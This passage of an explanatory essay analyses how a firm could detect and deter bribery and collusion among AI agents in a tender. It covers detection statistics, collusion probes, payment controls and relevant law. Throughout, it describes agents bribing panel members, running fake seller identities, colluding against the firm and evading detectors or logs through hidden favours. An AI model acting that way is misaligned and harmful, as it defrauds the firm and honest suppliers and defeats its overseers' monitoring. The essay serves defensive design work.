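A reviewer of voting records can check whether a panel member departed from its usual position in a way that helped someone who returned the favour. *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading* (Guerrero and Matter, 2016) did this with more than 9 million votes cast in the US Congress over 40 years. In vote trading, or logrolling, two legislators support each other's bills. This is a normal part of politics and need not involve money, but it leaves a trace similar to that of a bribe.

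Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate each legislator's usual position from votes that were not close, because nobody has much reason to buy a vote that won't matter.
2. Use that position to predict votes decided by a margin of five or fewer. A yes vote is a deviation if the model had given it a low probability, such as 10%.
3. Identify who benefited by looking up the bill's sponsors and co-sponsors.
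4. Check whether the beneficiary also deviated to support a bill sponsored by the first legislator.

Some deviations will match by chance, so Guerrero and Matter simulate random deviations for comparison. Their index is

$$\ell = \frac{t - \bar t_0}{1 - \bar t_0}, \qquad t = \frac{2R}{W},$$

where $R$ is the number of legislators with at least one returned deviation, $W$ is the total number of deviations, and $\bar t_0$ is the average of $t$ in the simulations. For example, if 15 legislators have returned deviations out of 100 in total, $t$ is 0.30. If chance would give 0.10, the index is 0.20 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.22. A value above zero suggests trading.

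The researchers found more vote trading in the Senate than in the House, much of it between parties, and less trading in recent years. However, they set the cutoff for a deviation at the highest value that still gave a positive and statistically significant index, which favours finding trades. They acknowledge that the method can't confirm any particular trade. It measures how common trading is in a group, so its results would be weak evidence against one panel member.

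To apply the method to the tender, the reviewer would estimate how each member normally weighs price and quality, then look for unexpected votes for A. A member who sold a vote would usually receive a payment or a benefit in kind, not another vote. Dal Bó's pivotal bribes can produce one-sided votes. Because the method treats such votes as sincere, they would distort the estimate of a member's usual position.

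A three-member panel may not vote often enough for these statistics. But the firm owns the panel agents, so unlike Congress, it can give a copy of the member the same bids many times, without A's messages or payment, and count how often the copy votes for A. The copy has to use the same model version, instructions and memory, or any difference between its votes and the member's might have nothing to do with the payment.

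### One owner behind several agents

All of these tests can fail if one owner acts through several agents that look unrelated. In the invented table of fines, suppose half of the 40 payments for jobs with 10 mistakes came from other agents with the same owners as the suppliers. Those 20 jobs, with their lower fines, would then appear in the unpaid column. The average fine in that column would fall from $100 to about $73, and the apparent discount would shrink from $40 to about $13.

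*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market with 12 sellers and 12 buyers. One deceptive agent controlled three, six or nine of the sellers, each with its own identity and reputation, and advertised poor cars as better ones. When an identity's rating fell below 0.3, the agent replaced it with a new one that started at 0.8, so past misconduct no longer counted against the agent.

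The deceptive agent took less than 5% of the sellers' revenue with three false identities and, depending on the buyers' model, 10% to 17% with nine. Instructions to check prices, descriptions and reputations reduced its share by about 30% when it had six identities. Karten and colleagues also trained a small model to detect the fraud. Its detection rate rose from 88% to 92%, a small gain given that the rate moved between 87% and 95% during training.

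This shows why a good reputation means little if starting again is easy. It doesn't show that an agent can work out who controls a group of identities, because the buyers were trying to spot bad cars, not common ownership. The reviewer should group agents by their verified owner, not just by who funded their wallets, before running any of the four tests, and add up the payments for each group.

### False alarms and human review

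Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms if bribes are rare. Suppose agents make 1,000,000 payments, 0.1% of them improper, and a test catches 95% of the improper payments but wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Proper | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
| Total | 20,930 | 979,070 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 20,930 flagged payments, or 4.5%, are improper. If the firm fined every payer the test flagged, about 21 of every 22 fines would be wrong. For half of the flags to be correct, the test would have to flag fewer than one in 1,000 proper payments.

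Published accuracy figures can hide this problem because researchers often test on data with plenty of misconduct. In the Finnish data, about a third of the tenders were rigged, and 57% of the flags were correct. If only 1% had been rigged, fewer than 3% of the flags would have been correct at the same error rates.

The choice of test cases can also make a detector look better than it is. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) examined detectors that read a language model's internal activity while it takes part in a committee. Earlier tests compared agents told to collude with agents that were not. When Mohsin and Rahman added agents that were told to collude but refused, one published detector did no better than chance at separating them from the colluders. Another flagged 85% of the refusers and 88% of the colluders.

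They also found that a rule based only on the votes identified collusion almost perfectly afterwards but detected nothing before the vote. They recommend scoring every attempt before the outcome is known. A detector they trained on agents' own choices caught 45% of attempts when set to raise false alarms in 1% of honest cases. At those rates, it would flag 10,440 of the million payments, and 4.3% of the flags would be correct. Anyone testing a bribery detector should also include panel members that received A's offer and turned it down, or the detector may learn to recognise offers instead of corrupt votes.

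A flagged payment should therefore go to a person for review, not trigger a penalty. At ten minutes each, 20,930 reviews would take almost 3,500 hours, so most firms would need to narrow the list first. A second test with the same error rates, run only on the flagged payments, would keep about 903 improper payments and 400 proper ones, so 69% of the remaining flags would be correct. These figures assume that the two tests' errors are independent, but a large, unusual payment for honest work might set off both.

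The reviewer should then look at the offer, the delivery and the recipient's decision, starting with the cases where the decision cost the firm the most rather than those with the largest payments. Checking a random sample of unflagged payments would also help, because otherwise the firm never learns how many bribes the test misses. Many cartel investigations start with a whistleblower or a member that confesses in return for leniency, and statistical tests then help show how far the scheme went. A panel member that reports A's offer could give the firm a similar starting point.

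## Rules and limits on payments between agents

A may finish the job before a reviewer proves that it bought a vote. The firm would prefer to stop the payment or make it unprofitable, without blocking the $300 that A pays B for honest work. The table lists the main controls in the order they act.

| Control | Stops or exposes | Misses | Cost to the $300 subcontract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Large transfers | $1 to a rival, $50 for a vote | Blocks it if the cap is too low |
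| Approved recipients | $50 to an unlisted panel member | $1 to B, if B is a listed supplier | A's owner must list B first |
| Mandate | Spending outside a stated purpose | A bribe labelled as a permitted service | A's owner must define the job |
| Verified owners | Payment through an anonymous second agent | Bribes between known owners | An identity check for B's owner |
| Ban on paying judges, voters and monitors | $50 for a vote, free computing time for the overseer | $1 to B | None, unless B also judges |
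| Second approval | Payments that look odd to a person | Payments too small to review | Delay |
| Escrow until delivery | Payments with no deliverable | $50 for a worthless document check | B waits for its money |
| Declarations by both sides | Payments that only one side reports | Payments that both sides hide | One extra entry each |
| Review and repayment | Recorded bribes | Unrecorded favours | Some wrongful claims |
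| Withdrawal of the recipient | A bought vote, if the case is still open | The damage from a finished job | None |
| Owner liability | Bribes that an owner could have prevented | Owners who can't pay or can't be found | Insurance or a deposit |

A's owner can set the first three controls on its own, and payment companies already sell them. These controls protect an owner from its own agent, but an owner who wants to bribe the panel can raise the cap or approve the recipient. The firm therefore has to impose the other controls as conditions of entry.

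### Before the payment

Circle lets owners cap how much an agent's wallet can move per transaction, day, week and month. If the owner sets no cap, the wallet can move 100 USDC a month. Caps limit payments by size, and the honest payment in the tender is the largest. Under the default, A couldn't pay B $300 for two languages, but it could pay a panel member $50 for a vote and also make 50 payments of $1 to rivals in the same month.

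Caps would be more useful if they also counted promises. When an agent gives another address permission to withdraw money later, Circle already counts the full amount against the cap immediately. If the firm treated offers the same way, the $2,000 penalty that protects A's $1 deal with B would exceed a $500 limit, even though it never falls due. Geffner and colleagues' cap on promises works on the same principle. But the three $11 promises to the panel would still fit under the $500 limit.

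Owners can also list the addresses that a Circle wallet is allowed or forbidden to pay. The owner confirms each change with a code sent by email, which is little protection if the agent can read that inbox. A new rule doesn't cancel permissions already granted. If A had let a panel member withdraw $50 before the owner blocked the member's address, the member could still collect the money outside Circle.

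Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes a similar control, a separate card for each agent that the owner can restrict to certain kinds of business. But if A's card works only at translation companies, A can still use it to pay B, a translation company, either for translations or to withdraw.

An owner could also base the limit on test results. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that an agent's economic permissions depend on its weakest score in robustness audits, which include a measure of how well it obeys constraints. Under this scheme, certification fades over time and auditors retest agents at random. These audits might catch an agent that bribes against its instructions, but an agent that reliably follows instructions is also useful to an owner who wants to bribe someone.

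Knowing who the owners are is more valuable to the firm. The identity company Proof offers a protocol called x401. According to Proof's *x401*, a website can use it to ask an agent for evidence that an identified person authorised its request. That person proves their identity once, with a government document and a biometric check, and then signs a mandate naming the agent, the merchant, the type of action, the maximum amount and the time window. Proof says that the main agent-payment frameworks from Visa, Stripe, Mastercard and Google don't define who is behind an agent. Proof has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells a remedy, but the trade publication Forkast describes the same gap.

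Some large companies currently refuse outside agents. *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reports that Amazon blocked Meta's shopping agent Muse two weeks after its launch in September 2026, and that JPMorgan Chase prohibits outside agents from using customer accounts. A common format for identifying agents might make such bans unnecessary. *OpenID Connect Agent Identity Claims for Autonomous AI Agents*, an individual's IETF draft and not a standard, would add an agent's owner, authorised capabilities and sanctions-screening status to an existing login system.

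Identity checks would expose A's owner if the owner paid the panel through a second agent registered in its own name, but not if it found someone else to register that agent. The checks also take a freelance translator about as much effort as a large agency, though the freelancer's jobs are much smaller.

### Agents that nobody may pay

The most useful rule for the tender is probably a ban on giving or promising anything of value to an agent that judges, votes or monitors. A reviewer would no longer have to prove what the payer intended. A's $50 thank-you gift would break the rule whether or not A wanted a vote. The promise that never comes due would also break it. Honest subcontracting would still be allowed, because B has none of those roles.

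The firm can enforce part of the ban through the accounts it provides. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that agents may need only permission to spend, while the company's treasury keeps the money. A panel agent set up this way could buy document checks from a fixed budget but would have no balance for others to pay into. If a panel agent needs a wallet, anyone can send it stablecoins without asking, so the firm's software should move unexpected money to a holding account and report it.

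Computing time is harder to block, because A can supply it without using the firm's accounts. The firm would have to restrict which outside services the overseer can use. The ban should also last for some time after the decision, or A could pay later.

The firm wants A and B to be able to trade, so it needs a separate rule for payments between rivals. It could prohibit any payment that depends on whether or how another supplier bids. This would prohibit the $1 deal and allow the $300 subcontract, but it works only if the firm can see what the payment depends on.

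### When the money moves

A second approval gives someone else a chance to notice a strange payment. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes a consumer wallet in which a person must approve every request before the agent receives a way to pay, although Stripe plans to let people relax this requirement. With Stripe's business cards, the owner's software has two seconds by default to approve or decline a charge before the card's standard rules apply, which is too little time for a person to read a contract.

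The approver should also work for someone other than the payer. A's owner might approve a bribe, while the firm would ask why a panel member was selling document checks to a bidder. A five-minute review by someone earning $30 an hour costs $2.50. That is reasonable for a $300 subcontract but more than the entire payment in the $1 deal, so a firm might review only large payments and miss a small bribe that could rig its tender.

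Under escrow, a third party holds A's $300 until B delivers the two files. This protects A from paying for nothing and B from working for nothing. It also makes a payment without a deliverable easier to spot. But escrow can also make bribery easier, because neither A nor the panel member has to trust the other to keep the deal. The firm should therefore allow escrow to release money only for a delivery, never for a vote, a bid or a fine.

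Someone still has to judge the quality of the work, since a panel member could deliver a genuine but worthless document check for $50. If another agent judges the work, the ban on payments should cover that agent too, because it is also worth bribing.

Declarations work best when the two sides have different interests. A and B would each report the $300, and software would match the entries. If A reported paying a panel member $50, the firm could check that against the member's account. Evidence from taxation supports this approach. In a Danish field experiment, *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues found almost no evasion on income that employers or banks had also reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. However, A and B both gain from the $1 deal, so both have a reason to leave it out.

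The firm would also need declarations for individual purchases. In Mastercard's *Agent Pay for Machines*, agents pay with vouchers that are not on a blockchain, and sellers combine transactions before settlement. A single settled amount could therefore include both payment for honest work and a bribe. Stripe's cards partly solve this, because the owner can attach an order number to a card and match each charge to the task that caused it.

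### After the payment

If the firm discovers the $50 before the panel has decided, it can replace the bribed member and ask the replacement to cast a new vote. This takes little effort, but the firm shouldn't do it automatically. If any payment disqualified its recipient, A could send $50 to the member most likely to vote for C and have that member removed. A member that promptly reports money it didn't ask for should normally stay, and the firm should investigate the sender.

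Repaying the $1 bribe, or even the firm's $200 loss, is too weak a penalty to deter the deal. A earns $399 instead of $200, a gain of $199. If reviewers catch one such deal in ten, A profits on average unless the penalty is at least $1,990. But high penalties make mistakes expensive for honest suppliers. If a reviewer wrongly penalised B once in 200 jobs, a $2,000 penalty would add an average of $10 to the cost of each job.

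An agent has no money except its owner's, so the owner has to pay the penalty. Many US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which recognises contracts formed by software even if no person reviewed them. This helps hold owners to the ordinary deals their agents make. Criminal laws are harder to apply when they require intent. If A's owner wrote only "win this tender" and A came up with the bribe on its own, a prosecutor might struggle to show that any person intended it.

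The firm can avoid that problem with a contract in which every owner, when it registers, accepts responsibility for its agent's payments, including those the owner didn't order. The owner chose the model, wrote the instructions and funded the wallet, so it is usually in the best position to prevent a bribe.

Existing guarantees cover losses from mistaken payments. In September 2026 the payments company Ant International introduced an account that an agent can hold. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) reports that Ant covers all losses when someone tricks the agent with a malicious prompt or the agent misreads an instruction. This guarantee could compensate A's owner for a payment made by mistake. The article describes no cover for a firm that loses money because A paid a bribe as intended.

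### What human rules already cover

Laws on bribery and lobbying use the same tools, such as bans, records, disclosure and identity checks. Under US competition law, an agreement between rivals to rig bids is a crime even if it didn't raise the price. If A's and B's owners agreed that B would stay out, using software to carry out the deal wouldn't excuse them. The law is less clear if B's algorithm learns from A's payments and B's owner never agrees to anything.

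US federal contracting has a broader rule for bidders. *52.203-2 Certificate of Independent Price Determination* makes each bidder certify that it has not tried, and will not try, to restrict competition by persuading another company to bid or not to bid. Because the rule covers attempts, it would apply to A's offer even if B refused. It still allows subcontracting for purposes other than restricting competition.

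The signatory must be the person responsible for setting the prices, or someone authorised in writing to certify for that person. This rule doesn't fit a bidder whose software chooses the quote. A private firm could adapt the certificate by requiring each owner to certify what its agent has done and will do.

US kickback rules cover payments to contractors and subcontractors, as well as to their employees. CustomsMobile's *52.203-7 Anti-Kickback Procedures*, a copy of the federal clause, defines kickbacks to include gifts, credits and any "thing of value" provided to improperly obtain or reward favourable treatment. If the firm needed the translation for a federal contract, A's $50 could count as a kickback even though it would go into the firm's own account. Free computing time could count too.

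The clause also requires contractors to have reasonable procedures for preventing and detecting kickbacks. According to eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, a contracting officer can deduct the amount of a kickback from what the government owes. Under the statute behind the clause, someone who knowingly takes part can owe twice the kickback plus a penalty for each occurrence, and an employer can owe the amount of a kickback that its employee paid. The employer rule is a useful model for the liability of an agent's owner, although software is not an employee.

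*3.502-3 Contract clause* requires the clause only in contracts above $200,000 and exempts commercial products and services, so a $1,000 translation would fall outside it. The statute still bans kickbacks in smaller federal contracts, but the contractor has no contractual duty to maintain procedures against them.

The accounting provisions of the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act require companies with securities registered in the United States to keep accurate records in reasonable detail and have controls that give reasonable assurance that management authorised their transactions. If A's owner is such a company and its books list the $50 bribe as a document check, the false entry is itself a violation. The government doesn't have to prove that the recipient was a foreign official, and it doesn't matter that software made the entry. These provisions are probably the closest existing rules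 to an audit log requirement, but they don't cover most private companies, and they don't require the companies they do cover to record refused offers.

Gift rules limit what recipients may accept. US executive-branch employees may generally accept unsolicited gifts worth up to $20 at a time and $50 a year from the same source, but not cash. These limits allow harmless hospitality without anyone having to argue about motives. They apply to employees, so sending computing time to an agency's scoring software wouldn't clearly break them.

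Lobbying registers have a similar gap. The US Lobbying Disclosure Act requires reports on the issues lobbyists worked on, the institutions they contacted, and the money involved. It defines a lobbyist as an individual, so a company that contacts officials only through software may have nothing to report. The reports also don't link spending to an official's later decisions.

The "travel rule" requires financial businesses, including crypto exchanges, to pass along the names of the sender and recipient with a transfer. The US version applies to transfers of $3,000 or more, well above any payment in the tender. The European Union's version has no minimum for transfers between crypto businesses, so it could identify both customers behind a $50 bribe. But it doesn't apply if A and the panel member use wallets that no such business manages, and it doesn't require a record of what the money is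 for.

### Do bans and disclosure work?

Some of the best evidence comes from medicine, where drug companies give doctors meals and other benefits. Larkin, Ang and colleagues (2017), in *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing*, studied 19 US medical centres that restricted visits and gifts from sales staff. Relative to other doctors' prescribing, the market share of the promoted drugs fell by 1.67 percentage points from an average of 19.3%. The restrictions changed decisions modestly, and because they also limited sales visits, the change wasn't necessarily due to the loss of gifts.

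Disclosure can also help limit purchased influence. In *Let the Sunshine In* (2020), Guo, Sriram and Manchanda compared doctors in Massachusetts, which had introduced a payment disclosure law, with doctors just across the border. Prescriptions fell in all three classes of drugs they studied. The researchers attribute this partly to doctors monitoring themselves. A language model might not respond to disclosure in the same way, and the study did not measure bribery.

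A firm could run a similar comparison more easily. It could ban side payments in some tenders, require disclosure in others and apply neither rule in the rest, then measure prices and quality as well as the number of recorded payments.

### Who should read the log

Giving every agent the full log is the worst option, because it could encourage both bribery and price-fixing.

Owners should see their own agents' entries. A's owner could then notice a $50 payment it never authorised. This does not help against bribes the owner wanted, and B's owner has no reason to report a $1 deal it likes.

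Research on politicians gives some support for making payment logs public. In *Disclosure by Politicians*, Djankov, La Porta and colleagues (2010) compared disclosure rules in 175 countries and found that public disclosure was associated with lower corruption, while disclosure only to parliament was not. This doesn't prove that publication reduced corruption, since less corrupt countries may be more willing to publish, but it is a reason to be wary of logs that only insiders can read.

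Once the tendered job is over, the public could see the winner, the price and any proven violations. Journalists and researchers could then compare many firms' tenders, which one firm's auditor can't do. Publishing individual votes would let A check that it got what it paid for, so the firm should keep the votes secret from bidders and the public.

The full log should go to an independent auditor that can freeze a payment, remove a panel member and order a new vote. The auditor shouldn't report to the employee who runs the tender, because that person might want to hide a bad result. A second auditor could recheck a random sample of cases, since the first is an obvious target for bribes.

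Cryptography may reduce how much anyone has to reveal. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) recommends zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. For example, A could prove that all its recorded payments went to approved suppliers without telling C whom it paid or how much. The proof does not cover payments that A never recorded.

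### Two designs for a whole market

*Virtual Agent Economies* treats the individual controls as parts of a separate market for agents. Its "sandbox economy" is a set of linked digital markets whose boundary with the human economy can be more or less permeable. A fully closed market would be useless, because agents need to buy and sell things that people want. A special currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money, could limit how far problems spread. In the tender, the operator would be able to see transfers in that currency, but A's owner could still pay B's owner outside the market.

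The paper proposes three levels of oversight. AI overseers watch the market and flag suspicious activity. Automated adjudicators can then place temporary holds on accounts or transactions while they collect evidence, and human experts decide the hardest cases. A hold would give a reviewer time to ask about the $50 before the panel votes. It could also make B miss a deadline if B needed A's money to start work.

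A ban on paying rivals can go too far, as one of the paper's examples shows. Two personal assistants want to book the same hotel room for their users, and one pays the other to give way. If the room has a fixed price, both users can gain without harming the hotel. If the hotel is auctioning the room, the payment removes a competing bidder and may lower the price, as in the tender. The rule should therefore depend on whether the seller relies on competition between the agents.

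Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, propose stricter controls for a different reason. They worry that many limited agents could together develop the abilities of an artificial general intelligence, a system that can do any task people routinely do. But several of their measures would also limit purchased influence:

- Every agent has a permanent cryptographic identity linked to a verified legal owner, including any agent that another agent creates.
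- Agents register a role, which determines what they can do and what information they can see.
- Contracts release payment only when the work passes a check, if necessary by an independent AI judge.
- Agents post a bond before high-stakes tasks and forfeit it if an independent AI overseer finds malicious or negligent conduct.
- Tamper-resistant logs record transactions and decisions, while several independent bodies can investigate and intervene.

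A $2,000 bond would deter the $1 deal at the one-in-ten detection rate. If B could borrow at 10% a year, locking up that money for four days would cost it only about $2. But a freelancer who couldn't borrow $2,000 would have to turn down the job.

The paper also suggests considering very small taxes on interactions between agents to discourage spam. These would do little to deter bribes, because a one-cent charge would add 50% to the cost of a two-cent document check but only 0.02% to the cost of a $50 bribe.

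Both papers recommend holding groups of agents liable much as companies are. This could help when no single agent caused the harm, but the firm would need to define the group carefully. If A secretly bribed the panel, B's owner shouldn't have to pay just because B translated two of the languages.

Neither paper tests its design. *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends supervised pilot projects, such as managing a university's energy grid. In the later paper, Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures still need development. They also identify three problems that apply to the tender. Agents may keep their activity just below a known threshold, so some triggers should be secret. Safety checks can make careful agents slower and more expensive than careless ones. Finally, anyone who seizes the central controls could disable them or use them against others.

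### When controls push payments out of sight

If the firm makes payments difficult, A may switch to something the log doesn't capture. It could promise B work on an unrelated project, overpay for a real translation or take turns winning. Tirole expected hidden payments between people to take the form of favours for much the same reason. In the extreme case, the firm's ledger would show nothing wrong even though the tender was rigged.

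The controls would then look more effective in the log than they are. Suppose the controls stop 80 of 100 recorded bribes, but 50 of those 80 return as unrecorded favours. Recorded bribery falls by 80%, while actual bribery falls by only 30%. The firm should therefore judge a control by whether prices and quality improve, using the tests that compare similar decisions with and without a payment.

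This is a good argument against controlling every payment equally, but controls would still stop some bribes because favours are less convenient than money. B has to want what A offers and trust A to deliver it later. A learning algorithm may not be able to interpret an informal promise at all, and an agent without a memory of earlier tenders can't easily return a favour.

The firm can also make honest payments the easiest to record. A could pay B up to $300 for named files without a second approval, as long as both sides declare the payment and the files arrive. The firm could save the stricter controls for payments with no deliverable, payments whose conditions mention a bid or a vote, and anything given to the panel or the overseer. Honest suppliers would then have little reason to avoid the log, so a payment outside it would be more suspicious.
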